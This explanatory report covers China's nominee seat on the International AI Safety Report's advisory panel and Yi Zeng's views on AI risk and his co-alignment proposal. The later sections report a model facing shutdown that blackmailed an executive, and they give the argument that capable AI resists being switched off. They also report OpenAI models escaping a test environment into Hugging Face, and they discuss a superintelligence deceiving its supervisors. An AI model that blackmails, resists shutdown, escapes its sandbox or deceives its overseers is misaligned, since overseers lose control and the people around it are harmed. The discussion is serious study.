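# China's Seat on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, and Its Nominee Yi Zeng

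## How the panel works and what China's seat on it involves

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, the risks they carry and existing methods for managing those risks. The UK government commissioned it in November 2023 from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, who has chaired it since. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

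Governments do not write the Report, but each participating government names one person to its Expert Advisory Panel (the panel), which comments on drafts. China's nominee is Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China is one of the two leading developers of AI and has few seats in safety bodies that Western governments run, so it matters how much influence this seat gives it, which depends first on what a panel member can do.

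### The Bletchley mandate

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Some British politicians had opposed inviting China, but the UK kept the invitation, and Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. Reuters, in the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), called a Chinese vice-minister's attendance a first for Western efforts to manage AI's development. The Chinese delegation asked for cooperation on safety and governance, and for more representation of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). Wu also attended the government leaders' closed meetings on the second day, though nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses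 new risks* (2023), an analysis on the University of Southampton's website. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) also lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, as confirmed attendees.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They also recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws, which left China free to regulate as it liked.

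Bengio received the commission on the second day of the summit. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out its terms. He was to summarise existing research without producing new material or making policy recommendations. A panel of representatives from the countries at the summit and other partners would advise him. China can therefore claim a seat because it attended the Bletchley summit, just as Rwanda and Switzerland can.

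### From nomination to final text

The procedures date from 1 February 2024 and are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which uses the Report's earlier name. They are roughly as follows.

1. Each government that was at Bletchley nominates its own member, and the United Nations nominates one too. The document contains no provision for the Chair or the UK to turn a nominee down.
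2. The Chair settles the scope of the Report and appoints the people who write it, together with a group of senior advisers.
3. The panel meets at least twice during the development of each report, with the Chair presiding. Members give feedback on draft text. The Secretariat, an administrative staff that the UK set up, collates the comments and coordinates the edits.
4. The Chair and the Secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus. Where they fail, the Chair decides.
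5. Members then see a near-final version. Those who still disagree can have their differing views noted in the Report, in footnotes or an appendix.

The Chair has final authority over the content, down to the wording, and no member has a veto. *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government press release that introduced the panel, named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration for the Report's principles. Governments in the IPCC approve each summary for policymakers line by line, and a delegation can hold up a sentence it dislikes for hours. The Report's procedures have no equivalent step. The Bletchley signatories' nominees got the right to comment on other people's writing, which is less than Bengio suggested when he said in the same press release that the signatories would "all have a hand in its writing".

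The note of disagreement is also the only part of the procedures that would show an outsider what a particular member thought. The Secretariat gathers the panel's comments, but the procedures do not require it to publish them. If Zeng objected to a passage and the writers changed it, or Zeng then dropped the objection, a reader of the finished Report could not tell.

It is less certain how far these rules governed the latest edition, because they applied to the interim report and the first full one and were meant to be reviewed before any further reports. In their short account of the process for the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that a consolidated draft goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society, and that the writers and the Chair then take in feedback "where appropriate". That account does not mention noting dissent.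 The practice may well have continued, but the evidence for it is firm only up to January 2025.

Besides their work on the drafts, members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the terms in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a membership list that officials last updated on 4 July 2025. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) provides some material for this by offering the executive summary in Chinese, Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish. The terms do not define what counts as promotion or set any consequence for a member who does none.

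The procedures also leave open how a member should relate to the government that nominated them. Some governments sent officials: in July 2025 Türkiye's member was a director general in its industry ministry, and Canada's was the country's chief science adviser. Others, including Brazil, Chile, India and China, sent academics. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution, but Zeng sits on the panel as a professor, and none of the lists shows him holding a ministry post. It is impossible to tell from the published rules whether he clears comments with anyone in Beijing before making them. The terms used for members also vary between "nominees" and "representatives". The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026) calls the country's member "Australia's representative".

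### China's entry on the lists, 2024 to 2026

The UK announced the first panel on 1 February 2024, with 32 members: one each from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The Independent reported in *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* that both the US and China had a member on it. When the interim report appeared three months later, UK AISI, the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and host of the Secretariat, again gave the membership as 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, had joined by the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which lists the panel's members.

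| List | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First panel, February 2024 | Has a member | Has a member |
| Bengio, January 2025 | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce |
| UK government, July 2025 | Yi Zeng, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Abby Warren, Department of Commerce |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | China listed; Yi Zeng among the authors | Not listed |

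The last row needs some explanation. The 2026 edition names the nominating countries, China among them, but sends readers to a web page for the members themselves. Zeng's name is in the list of authors instead, which Bengio and colleagues give without countries. After the senior advisers comes a separate alphabetical run of 32 names, from Leandro Angelo Aguirre to Liming Zhu, and Zeng is the last but one. The abstract gives the panel as nominees of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, which also makes 32. Most of the names match the July 2025 list, so the run is almost certainly the panel, and Zeng is the only person in it whom any list connects with China. (Zhu, whose name might mislead a reader, is the Australian member.)

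China has thus had the same nominee from the first full edition to the latest one. Many other governments had less continuity. Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and the US replaced their members between January and July 2025, and Australia and the Philippines had vacancies that summer.

### Contributors whom the Chair chose

Besides Zeng, the report has had contributors from Chinese institutions who do not hold China's seat on the panel. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, were senior advisers for the January 2025 and February 2026 editions. They were also senior advisers for the second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a shorter supplement from November 2025. Under the 2024 procedures, senior advisers give the writers direction and support, so they are somewhat closer to the drafting than a panel member who comes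 to two meetings.

Kwan Yee Ng was a member of the writing group for both full editions. According to Oxford AIGI's staff profile, *Kwan Yee Ng*, Ng is a senior programme manager at Concordia AI whose work includes managing its engagement with the UN and the AI safety summits. Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology also wrote for the 2025 edition, but not for the next one.

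The Chair appointed all four, and Beijing had no formal say in their selection. Their presence is therefore evidence more of Bengio's wish to include Chinese expertise than of Chinese policy. Only Zeng's place depends on a government's nomination.

Chinese industry has a smaller role, which has shrunk. The AI developer Zhipu was among the companies that reviewed the 2025 edition. The 18 companies listed as reviewers of the 2026 edition include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and South Korea's Naver, but none from China. Bengio and colleagues give no reason, and a Chinese company could have been invited but declined or not replied.

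### The American exit and the phrase "backed by China"

Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, held the American seat on the panel in July 2025. By February 2026 the US was no longer among the nominating countries, and their number had fallen from 30 to 29. When the report was published, Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the US objected to the content or was withdrawing from another international commitment, as it had from the World Health Organization in January 2026.

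This left China inside the process and the US outside it, and some journalists described the 2026 edition as backed by China, among others. The release for that edition, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), also describes it as "backed", but by a panel of nominees rather than by the countries themselves.

The Report claims less than the journalists did. Bengio and colleagues state on its contributors' page that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the Report endorses any particular policy. They add in the disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that "have supported its development". The Report therefore attributes to China only support for its development, not agreement with its findings.

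If the US could decline to sign, governments presumably had something to sign, or at least a chance to ask to be left off. The 2024 procedures describe no such step. China's continued listing might therefore reflect a decision in Beijing to stay, which would be a mild political signal, or it might mean only that nobody there asked for the name to be removed. Nothing that the Chair or the UK government has published settles which it was. In either case, China's government did not adopt the Report's conclusions.

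### How unusual the seat is

Unlike the panel, the network that links government AI safety institutes does not include China. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK's role as its coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as of the network's meeting in Seoul in summer 2026: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. At Bletchley, China had joined them in resolving to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety.

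China could take part through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that it presents abroad as its counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represented China in international conversations on AI, including those with other institutes, and did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. It may therefore be an awkward fit for a network that now focuses on testing methods.

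China is also not a member of the OECD, which has its own nominee on the panel. Its closest link to the OECD on AI is that in 2019 the G20 governments, including China's, welcomed AI principles that drew on the OECD's.

Chinese researchers can more easily take part in international AI safety work as individuals. Yao and Zhang sit with Bengio on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which draws on the Report, and so does Lan Xue, also of Tsinghua. But the Consensus is a gathering of scientists, and governments do not nominate its committee. China has a stronger position at the UN, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as its traditionally preferred venue. The candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, included two people from China,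 according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the Report's 2026 edition partly to complement the UN panel's work.

The seat carries modest powers, but it is a rare case of a Beijing nominee having a place in a safety process with a British and Canadian secretariat. Its future is open. The 2024 procedures call for a review of the panel's membership after each summit, and the summit in India took place in February 2026. The UK has agreed to provide the Secretariat until the participating countries find the Report a long-term international home. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a date for a third edition or of whom China would nominate for it.

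## What Yi Zeng has argued about AI risk and ethics

Outsiders cannot see what Yi Zeng tells the Report's writers, so his speeches, papers and interviews are the best guide to the views he brings to the panel. Since 2023 he has told audiences in New York, Washington and Beijing that AI could cause human extinction. His proposed remedy is unusual. He wants researchers to build AI with something like a self and a capacity for empathy, and he thinks people will have to change their own values too. (Another AI safety researcher with the same name works on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. Those papers are not by China's nominee.)

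### Career and posts

Zeng built his career at the Institute of Automation, where he directed a laboratory for brain-inspired AI, according to his undated homepage, the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab's *Yi Zeng*. Researchers in this field try to reproduce brain mechanisms, whereas most current AI learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and images. In May 2019 he led the team that published the Beijing AI Principles, a proposal for the long-term research, governance and planning of AI. The team said it wanted AI to benefit nature as well as humankind, and Zeng has included other species in his arguments ever since.

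Online biographies of Zeng tend to list old and current posts together. The table gives the dates that can be established.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | By July 2023; still there in January 2026 |
| Member, UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI | From October 2023; the body delivered its final report in September 2024 |
| Founding dean, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | By November 2024; still dean in July 2026 |
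| Founding director, Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment | By April 2025 |
| Member, China's national expert committee on AI governance | By April 2025; still introduced as a member in April 2026 |
| Chair professor, Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, Renmin University of China | By July 2026; still there in November 2026 |
| Head of the World Internet Conference's AI committee | By November 2026 |

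The date for Beijing-AISI comes from the Paris Peace Forum's speaker biography, *Zeng Yi*, and may be later than the actual founding. *Yi Zeng* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), also lists him in expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. UNESCO's member states agreed on their recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, so the UNESCO entry probably describes past work. The UN body he served on has also ended, but an American senator still introduced him as a member in April 2026.

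The move to Renmin University matters more here because the panel's lists place Zeng at the Academy. It is unclear whether he left the Academy or holds both posts, but the move need not affect his seat, since the government nominated him.

### The Security Council briefing

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI, with the UK presiding. It heard from two outside experts: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Zeng, who described his remarks as "my personal view". The verbatim record is *9381st meeting* (UN Security Council, 2023).

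Zeng told the Council that current AI systems, including generative AI, are information-processing tools that "have no real understanding" and so are not truly intelligent. He objected to chatbots writing "I think" because, in his view, the models contain no "I". He therefore argued that people should use AI for assistance but never let it replace their own decisions, and he applied this to both diplomacy and weapons. He feared that automated negotiations would amplify deception and distrust between countries. He said human control of weapons has to be effective as well as formal, and gave an operator with too much information to process as an example of ineffective control. He also said humans should always keep the final decision on nuclear weapons.

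He then said that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. In the near term, he said, people have found no way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses, and such a system would not even know what death is. In the long term, he argued, people have given a superintelligence no "practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and finding a solution could take decades. He suggested that people might first have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. The wording is slightly stronger in his own text of the speech, published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), where he also speaks of AI "replacing" humankind.

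Zeng can call a system unintelligent and also a threat to the species without contradiction, because his near-term worry is largely about people who trust a powerful tool with decisions it does not understand. A tool can do great damage in that way without being intelligent. The step from great damage to extinction is weaker, because he did not describe any sequence of events by which the exploitation of human weaknesses would kill everyone. His long-term argument is more familiar and does not have this gap, because a superintelligence would by definition have the means to do so.

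Zeng repeated the extinction warning in almost the same words at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, according to *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Guancha. He added that a loss of control over human actions, beginning with AI agents, would be a disaster for society. Guancha put the extinction warning in its headline, so he does not reserve it for foreign audiences.

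### The co-alignment proposal

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is Zeng's fullest account of what would give a superintelligence a reason to protect people. It starts from superalignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions when they are much smarter than humans. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This method fails once the answers are too difficult for people to judge.

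One alternative is to let a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. Zeng and colleagues accept that this has worked to some extent, as when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 and recovered much of its ability. They doubt it would work for a superintelligence, which could deceive its supervisor and would have no clear motive to keep accepting supervision.

They conclude that supervision from outside is necessary but cannot be sufficient, and that AI also needs motives of its own for behaving well. Their model is the evolution of morality in mammals, which they trace to parents' care for their young and its gradual extension to mates, kin and larger groups. AI would go through a comparable development:

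1. It acquires a self, which includes a perception of its own body, a store of its own experience, an awareness of the effects of its actions and a sense of its abilities.
2. It learns to tell itself apart from others and to infer what they believe and want, a capacity that psychologists call theory of mind.
3. It develops affective empathy, so that it shares others' feelings and cares about their interests.
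4. Moral intuition grows out of these capacities, then moral reasoning, and finally altruism that nobody has to enforce.

Zeng and colleagues put the self first because of a chain of reasoning that also explains the Security Council remarks. They borrow from Wang Yangming, a Ming-dynasty Confucian philosopher, the idea that there is neither good nor evil at the outset. In their account, training on human data then puts both into AI. Human feedback is meant to teach AI to know good from evil, but they argue that knowing requires understanding, which requires thinking, which requires a self. They assert these links without testing them. On this definition of understanding, no exam score or scientific result could show that a model understands anything, so the claim is more a philosophical position than a finding about current systems.

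Zeng and colleagues' plan retains outside oversight. Automated tests would be used to identify, explain and help correct differences between an AI's values and people's, while humans would set red lines and keep the final decision. They argue that this work has to begin while AI is still controllable, and compare it to teaching a child.

The last step is the most contentious. The authors see no reason why a superintelligence should keep to conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. People and AI would therefore have to work out shared values together, which is the "co" in co-alignment. Humans would respect the privacy of AI and adapt their laws, while AI would commit itself to altruism, safety and constraints on its behaviour. In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng says the human side is harder than the AI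 side because human minds change more slowly.

The 2025 paper contains no experiments. It cites two earlier studies by members of the team, in which agents with forms of empathy and self-imagination put others' interests before their own in dilemmas. These studies are some evidence that the idea can be programmed, but the agents were far less capable than a system that could outwit its makers.

### Objections to co-alignment

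The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to check whether such an AI really cares about people. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said at a panel on Capitol Hill in April 2026 that researchers cannot reliably give AI the goals they intend, and cannot tell whether a system is thinking of turning against them, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. At a recent workshop, he had asked a room of specialists who thought the second problem was solved, and nobody raised a hand. Empathy would be no easier to verify than any other goal. A system that models human minds well could imitate empathy convincingly, and Zeng and colleagues themselves warn that theory of mind could help an AI deceive and manipulate.

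Co-alignment makes this worse because it also lets human values change. If people gradually come to agree with an AI, they may have learned something from it or been manipulated by it. The gap between their values and the AI's closes in both cases, and people whose values have changed no longer have the old standard by which to notice the change. Zeng and colleagues could reply that the red lines and the ultimate human decision are meant to prevent this. But the people making that decision are the ones whose values have shifted, and the authors do not explain which values would have to stay fixed.

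The analogy to mammals also has a problem, as Krueger pointed out, because humans have a self, empathy and moral reasoning and still drive other species to extinction. Zeng often makes a similar comparison himself. He says a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants, so people who treat other creatures badly can hardly expect kindness from it. He told the panel that he disagreed with Krueger's pessimism, because people could become more humane and teach AI to be "super altruistic". That is a reason for people to behave better, but he gave no evidence that a superintelligence would follow a good example.

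How much an example can influence AI depends on where AI's bad behaviour comes from. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described an experiment in which a model due to be shut down found evidence of an executive's affair in the company's email and used it for blackmail. He explained this with an old prediction that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal will resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal afterwards. Zeng attributed the same behaviour to the training data. He said AI is "a mirror" and has so far done nothing harmful that people had not done before. His institute had sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for each.

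Better data and better human conduct would remove much of the danger if Zeng is right, but not if Tegmark is, in which case giving an AI a self that wants to exist might add to it. The 94 counterparts do not settle the question. Both explanations predict them, since people also resist death and deceive one another in pursuit of their goals. Zeng presented a related count at a Beijing forum in July 2026, days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026) reports that his team had listed 176 patterns of negative human behaviour and had seen fewer than 30 of them in large language models. He takes this to mean that most of the risks have yet to appear. It could also mean that models do not pick up every human vice, and only later models will show which reading is right.

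Zeng and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee" that a superintelligence would live in harmony with people, and that a failure on either side would be a failure overall. They do not claim to have solved the problem, nor do their critics on the panel have a working method of control. The proposal is best read as a research programme with an uncertain outcome, and that uncertainty is a good reason not to build a superintelligence yet.

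### The letters he signed

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. At the Capitol Hill panel, Zeng counted himself among the statement's backers, along with Tegmark and Tsinghua's Lan Xue. He repeated a comment he had made online at the time, that there is no scientific evidence that a superintelligence can be kept from bringing catastrophic risk, that there is no practical way to do so, and that the world is not ready for one.

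Zeng is also listed as a signatory of two 2023 letters on AI risk. The March pause letter asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The one-sentence extinction statement, published in May, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of the three texts, the 2025 statement makes the strongest demand, though only about superintelligence. "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI," Zeng told the panel.

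### Governance and the pace of development

Zeng discussed the same statement in an interview with the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The Chinese original, Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能（连线评论员）* (2026), appeared on 9 January, and China Daily published English excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026) on 12 February. Zeng said that safety must come first and that developers should not lower guardrails for fear of weakening a model. He concluded that it was better "to slow down a bit" than to risk something irreversible.

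Zeng argues that present and catastrophic harms need different methods, but that work on one is no reason to put off the other. In 2023 he asked the Security Council to consider a working group on both near-term and long-term challenges. In the interview, he said that developers could deal with privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models. He expected human feedback to fail for a superintelligence, and again pointed to moral intuition and empathy.

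Zeng prefers to pursue international AI governance through the UN. He told the Security Council that the UN "must play a central role" in a global framework. In the 2026 interview he called for continuing and deepening the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He argued that a country might build the first superintelligence alone but could not make it safe for everyone without international cooperation. In his view, the countries with the most advanced AI have the greatest duty to prevent reckless development. He also recommended the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative.

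Senator Bernie Sanders gave Zeng an American audience for these views at a panel in Washington. It was held on the evening of 29 April 2026 (the morning of 30 April in Beijing), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Zeng and Xue joined online. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others criticised the inclusion of Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if the two countries' presidents could sit down together, so could their scientists, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

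Zeng told the panel that agreement among experts was no longer enough and that governments needed measures they could carry out. He proposed few himself, but he did argue that nobody may ever be able to prove an AI completely safe, citing the results of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of mathematics and computation. This overstates what those results imply. They rule out a general procedure that could decide for every program whether it is safe, but engineers can still prove that particular programs have particular properties. His practical advice, to make AI as safe as possible before making it more powerful, does not depend on those results.

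By November 2026 his tone had changed somewhat. Xing (2026), in *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”*, reports an interview with Zeng at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The title reverses an old Chinese saying that one cannot have both the fish and the bear's paw. Zeng rejected the idea of a balance between safety and development, saying research had shown that a model could become highly safe with no real loss of ability. The interview contains no figures for this. He said safety rules were not there to limit development. He also said governments should offer safety as a public service by warning companies of hazards and helping to fix them, and that countries should tell one another about serious incidents.

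These proposals are more concrete than those he made in Washington, and easier for industry to accept. They don't strictly contradict what he said in January, when he was speaking of superintelligence rather than AI in general. But if safety does not reduce performance, one argument for going slower becomes weaker.

In his Wuzhen interview, Zeng did not mention the calls since September 2026 to slow AI development, though it would have been an occasion to respond to them. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have commented publicly on those calls or on the Report. Advisory panel members are meant to promote the Report in their own countries, but in the English excerpts from his People's Daily interview, published nine days after the 2026 edition, he recommends the UN's scientific panel.

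## How observers read China's part in the panel

Very few people have written specifically about China's seat on the panel. Most commentators ask whether China is serious about AI safety in general, and their conclusions apply only indirectly to the seat. Some think the Report needs China, some think China takes part mainly for diplomatic reasons, and some think it would rather work through the UN and its own organisations. Others think China should not take part at all. Some researchers hold more than one of the first three views.

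### The Report needs the countries that build advanced AI

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for including China. The paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It argues that governments need a shared scientific picture of AI's risks before they can coordinate, and that they will accept one only if the process represents their different perspectives as well as being scientifically rigorous. At the very least, it argues, the process should include the countries most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI.

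The paper calls China's inclusion "a crucial component of the report's success", referring to a possible handover of the Report from the UK to the network of AI safety institutes, not to Zeng's seat. The concern was that the network might not admit China. The handover has not happened, and China is still outside the network. The reasoning also applies to the panel, since it already includes a Chinese nominee.

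Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) names China among the countries whose scientists contributed to the Report's interim version. It argues that scientists can keep talking while their governments are rivals, because they work from evidence and are more comfortable admitting uncertainty, whereas governments cannot keep politics out of their negotiations. Chinese and Western researchers did so at a meeting on AI "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024.

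The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The paper does not mention the Report's panel, but it includes Zeng's Security Council briefing and his remarks to the Sanders panel. It also cites Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores, and Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for constantly refined measures "to forestall loss of control". If China's leaders share some of Zeng's fears, the seat could link the Report to people whom Beijing listens to.

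But MIRI chose the statements because they were encouraging, so readers can't tell from them how much weight safety has in Chinese policy. Zeng had also told the Security Council that he was giving his personal view, which is easy to forget when a list places him among vice-premiers.

Chatham House itself tempers the hopeful view by noting that scientific venues are not free of political influence, as disputes over technical standards have shown, and that policymakers can co-opt or reframe what experts say. A more serious problem is that the Report does not require governments' approval. Pouget and colleagues trace the IPCC's influence on national policy to governments' approval of its summaries, in a process that usually takes five to seven years. The Report gained speed and independence by doing without that approval, so Zeng's seat alone cannot produce the political acceptance that made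 China's inclusion seem crucial.

The Report may have had some influence in China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion among AI policy specialists. Participants noted that the Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. This is the best sign so far that the Report matters in Beijing, but the summary doesn't identify the speakers or the laws. Chinese officials could also have taken the categories from the published text without Zeng's help.

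### Participation as diplomacy

The main source for the more sceptical view is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study of CnAISDA, China's equivalent of the foreign safety institutes. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents, it concludes that the government's backing for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". It mentions Zeng's place on the panel only in passing, as one of the ways in which Chinese experts joined the international debate. Applying its conclusion to the seat is an inference, but a fair one, because both CnAISDA and the seat bring Chinese experts into contact with foreign counterparts without placing any obligation on Chinese developers.

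*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, lists CnAISDA's eight member institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Zeng's Institute of Automation. Zeng's own Beijing-AISI, which DigiChina says launched in September 2024, was not among them. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

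It named ten "experts" at its launch but no director. Singer and colleagues single out Andrew Yao, Lan Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, as notable figures in building it. Fu does not appear on its website but has been its main public advocate. In her article introducing it to foreign readers, she disputed Bengio's warnings about open-source models, arguing that the models' transparency makes problems easier to find. Zeng had promoted a similar idea earlier, announcing a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September, he showed an audience at the UN a slide about a Chinese research network roughly equivalent to a safety institute.

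CnAISDA began in February 2025. Singer and colleagues confirm that it launched in Paris that month, alongside the AI Action Summit, and DigiChina described its website on 6 February, ahead of an inaugural event planned for 11 February. MIRI gives the date as June 2025, which is when Singer and colleagues published their study.

In mid-2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the UK had set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test AI models, including for catastrophic risks, but they did so before it existed. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

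AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* extends the account to the summer of 2025. It appears to be by the same researchers and draws largely on their study, so it is not independent support. It reports that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made safety commitments in December 2024 that closely resembled those of developers elsewhere. A slightly expanded version published under CnAISDA's name the following July did not include DeepSeek. The essay concludes that CnAISDA had taken "little substantive action" on risks that could affect the whole world.

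Alex Colville, of the China Media Project, has a different objection, also about Chinese policy in general. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Colville argues that the state puts its own political security first. Standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025 require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and to update the questions every month. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies behind the December commitments contributed to the standards. Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named none and praised government policy instead.

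This is good evidence against assuming that Chinese and Western officials mean the same thing when they call for safe AI. It matters less for the Report, which spells out the risks it covers instead of relying on one contested word. Zeng's public warnings about extinction and loss of control are clearly not about censorship. Colville himself thinks both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

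Singer and colleagues offer the best argument against their own scepticism. They believe the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried, and they see signs that China's leaders have begun to take notice. In April 2025, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues also argue that prominent Chinese figures helped make AI safety a respectable subject in China by attending meetings abroad. If so, the people a government sends could change its thinking even if it filled the seat for prestige.

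Filling the seat required little of Beijing, which would probably have done so whether it cared about the risks or only about being present. The nomination is therefore weak evidence for either motive and gives sceptics less support than they might hope. A more demanding step, such as requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks before Chinese companies release their most capable models, would reveal much more about Beijing's motives.

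### The UN and organisations of China's own

Other observers look at where China puts more of its diplomatic effort. Tanner and colleagues write that China has ambitions to build "an alternative institutional structure" for governing AI. They are describing China's diplomacy as a whole, not its conduct on the panel, and their evidence comes mostly from the summer of 2026.

The UN Scientific Panel has a much wider mandate than the Report. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Zeng is not on the panel, although he served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute, and Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).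 Their backgrounds are more in industry than in Zeng's field of AI ethics and safety. This may not reflect a choice by Beijing, because the UN Secretary-General proposed the members.

Bengio co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presented it the following week in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 UN member states. The findings cover seven areas and deal with AI's benefits as well as its risks. They also show that computing power is concentrated, with the US holding about 75 per cent of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence.

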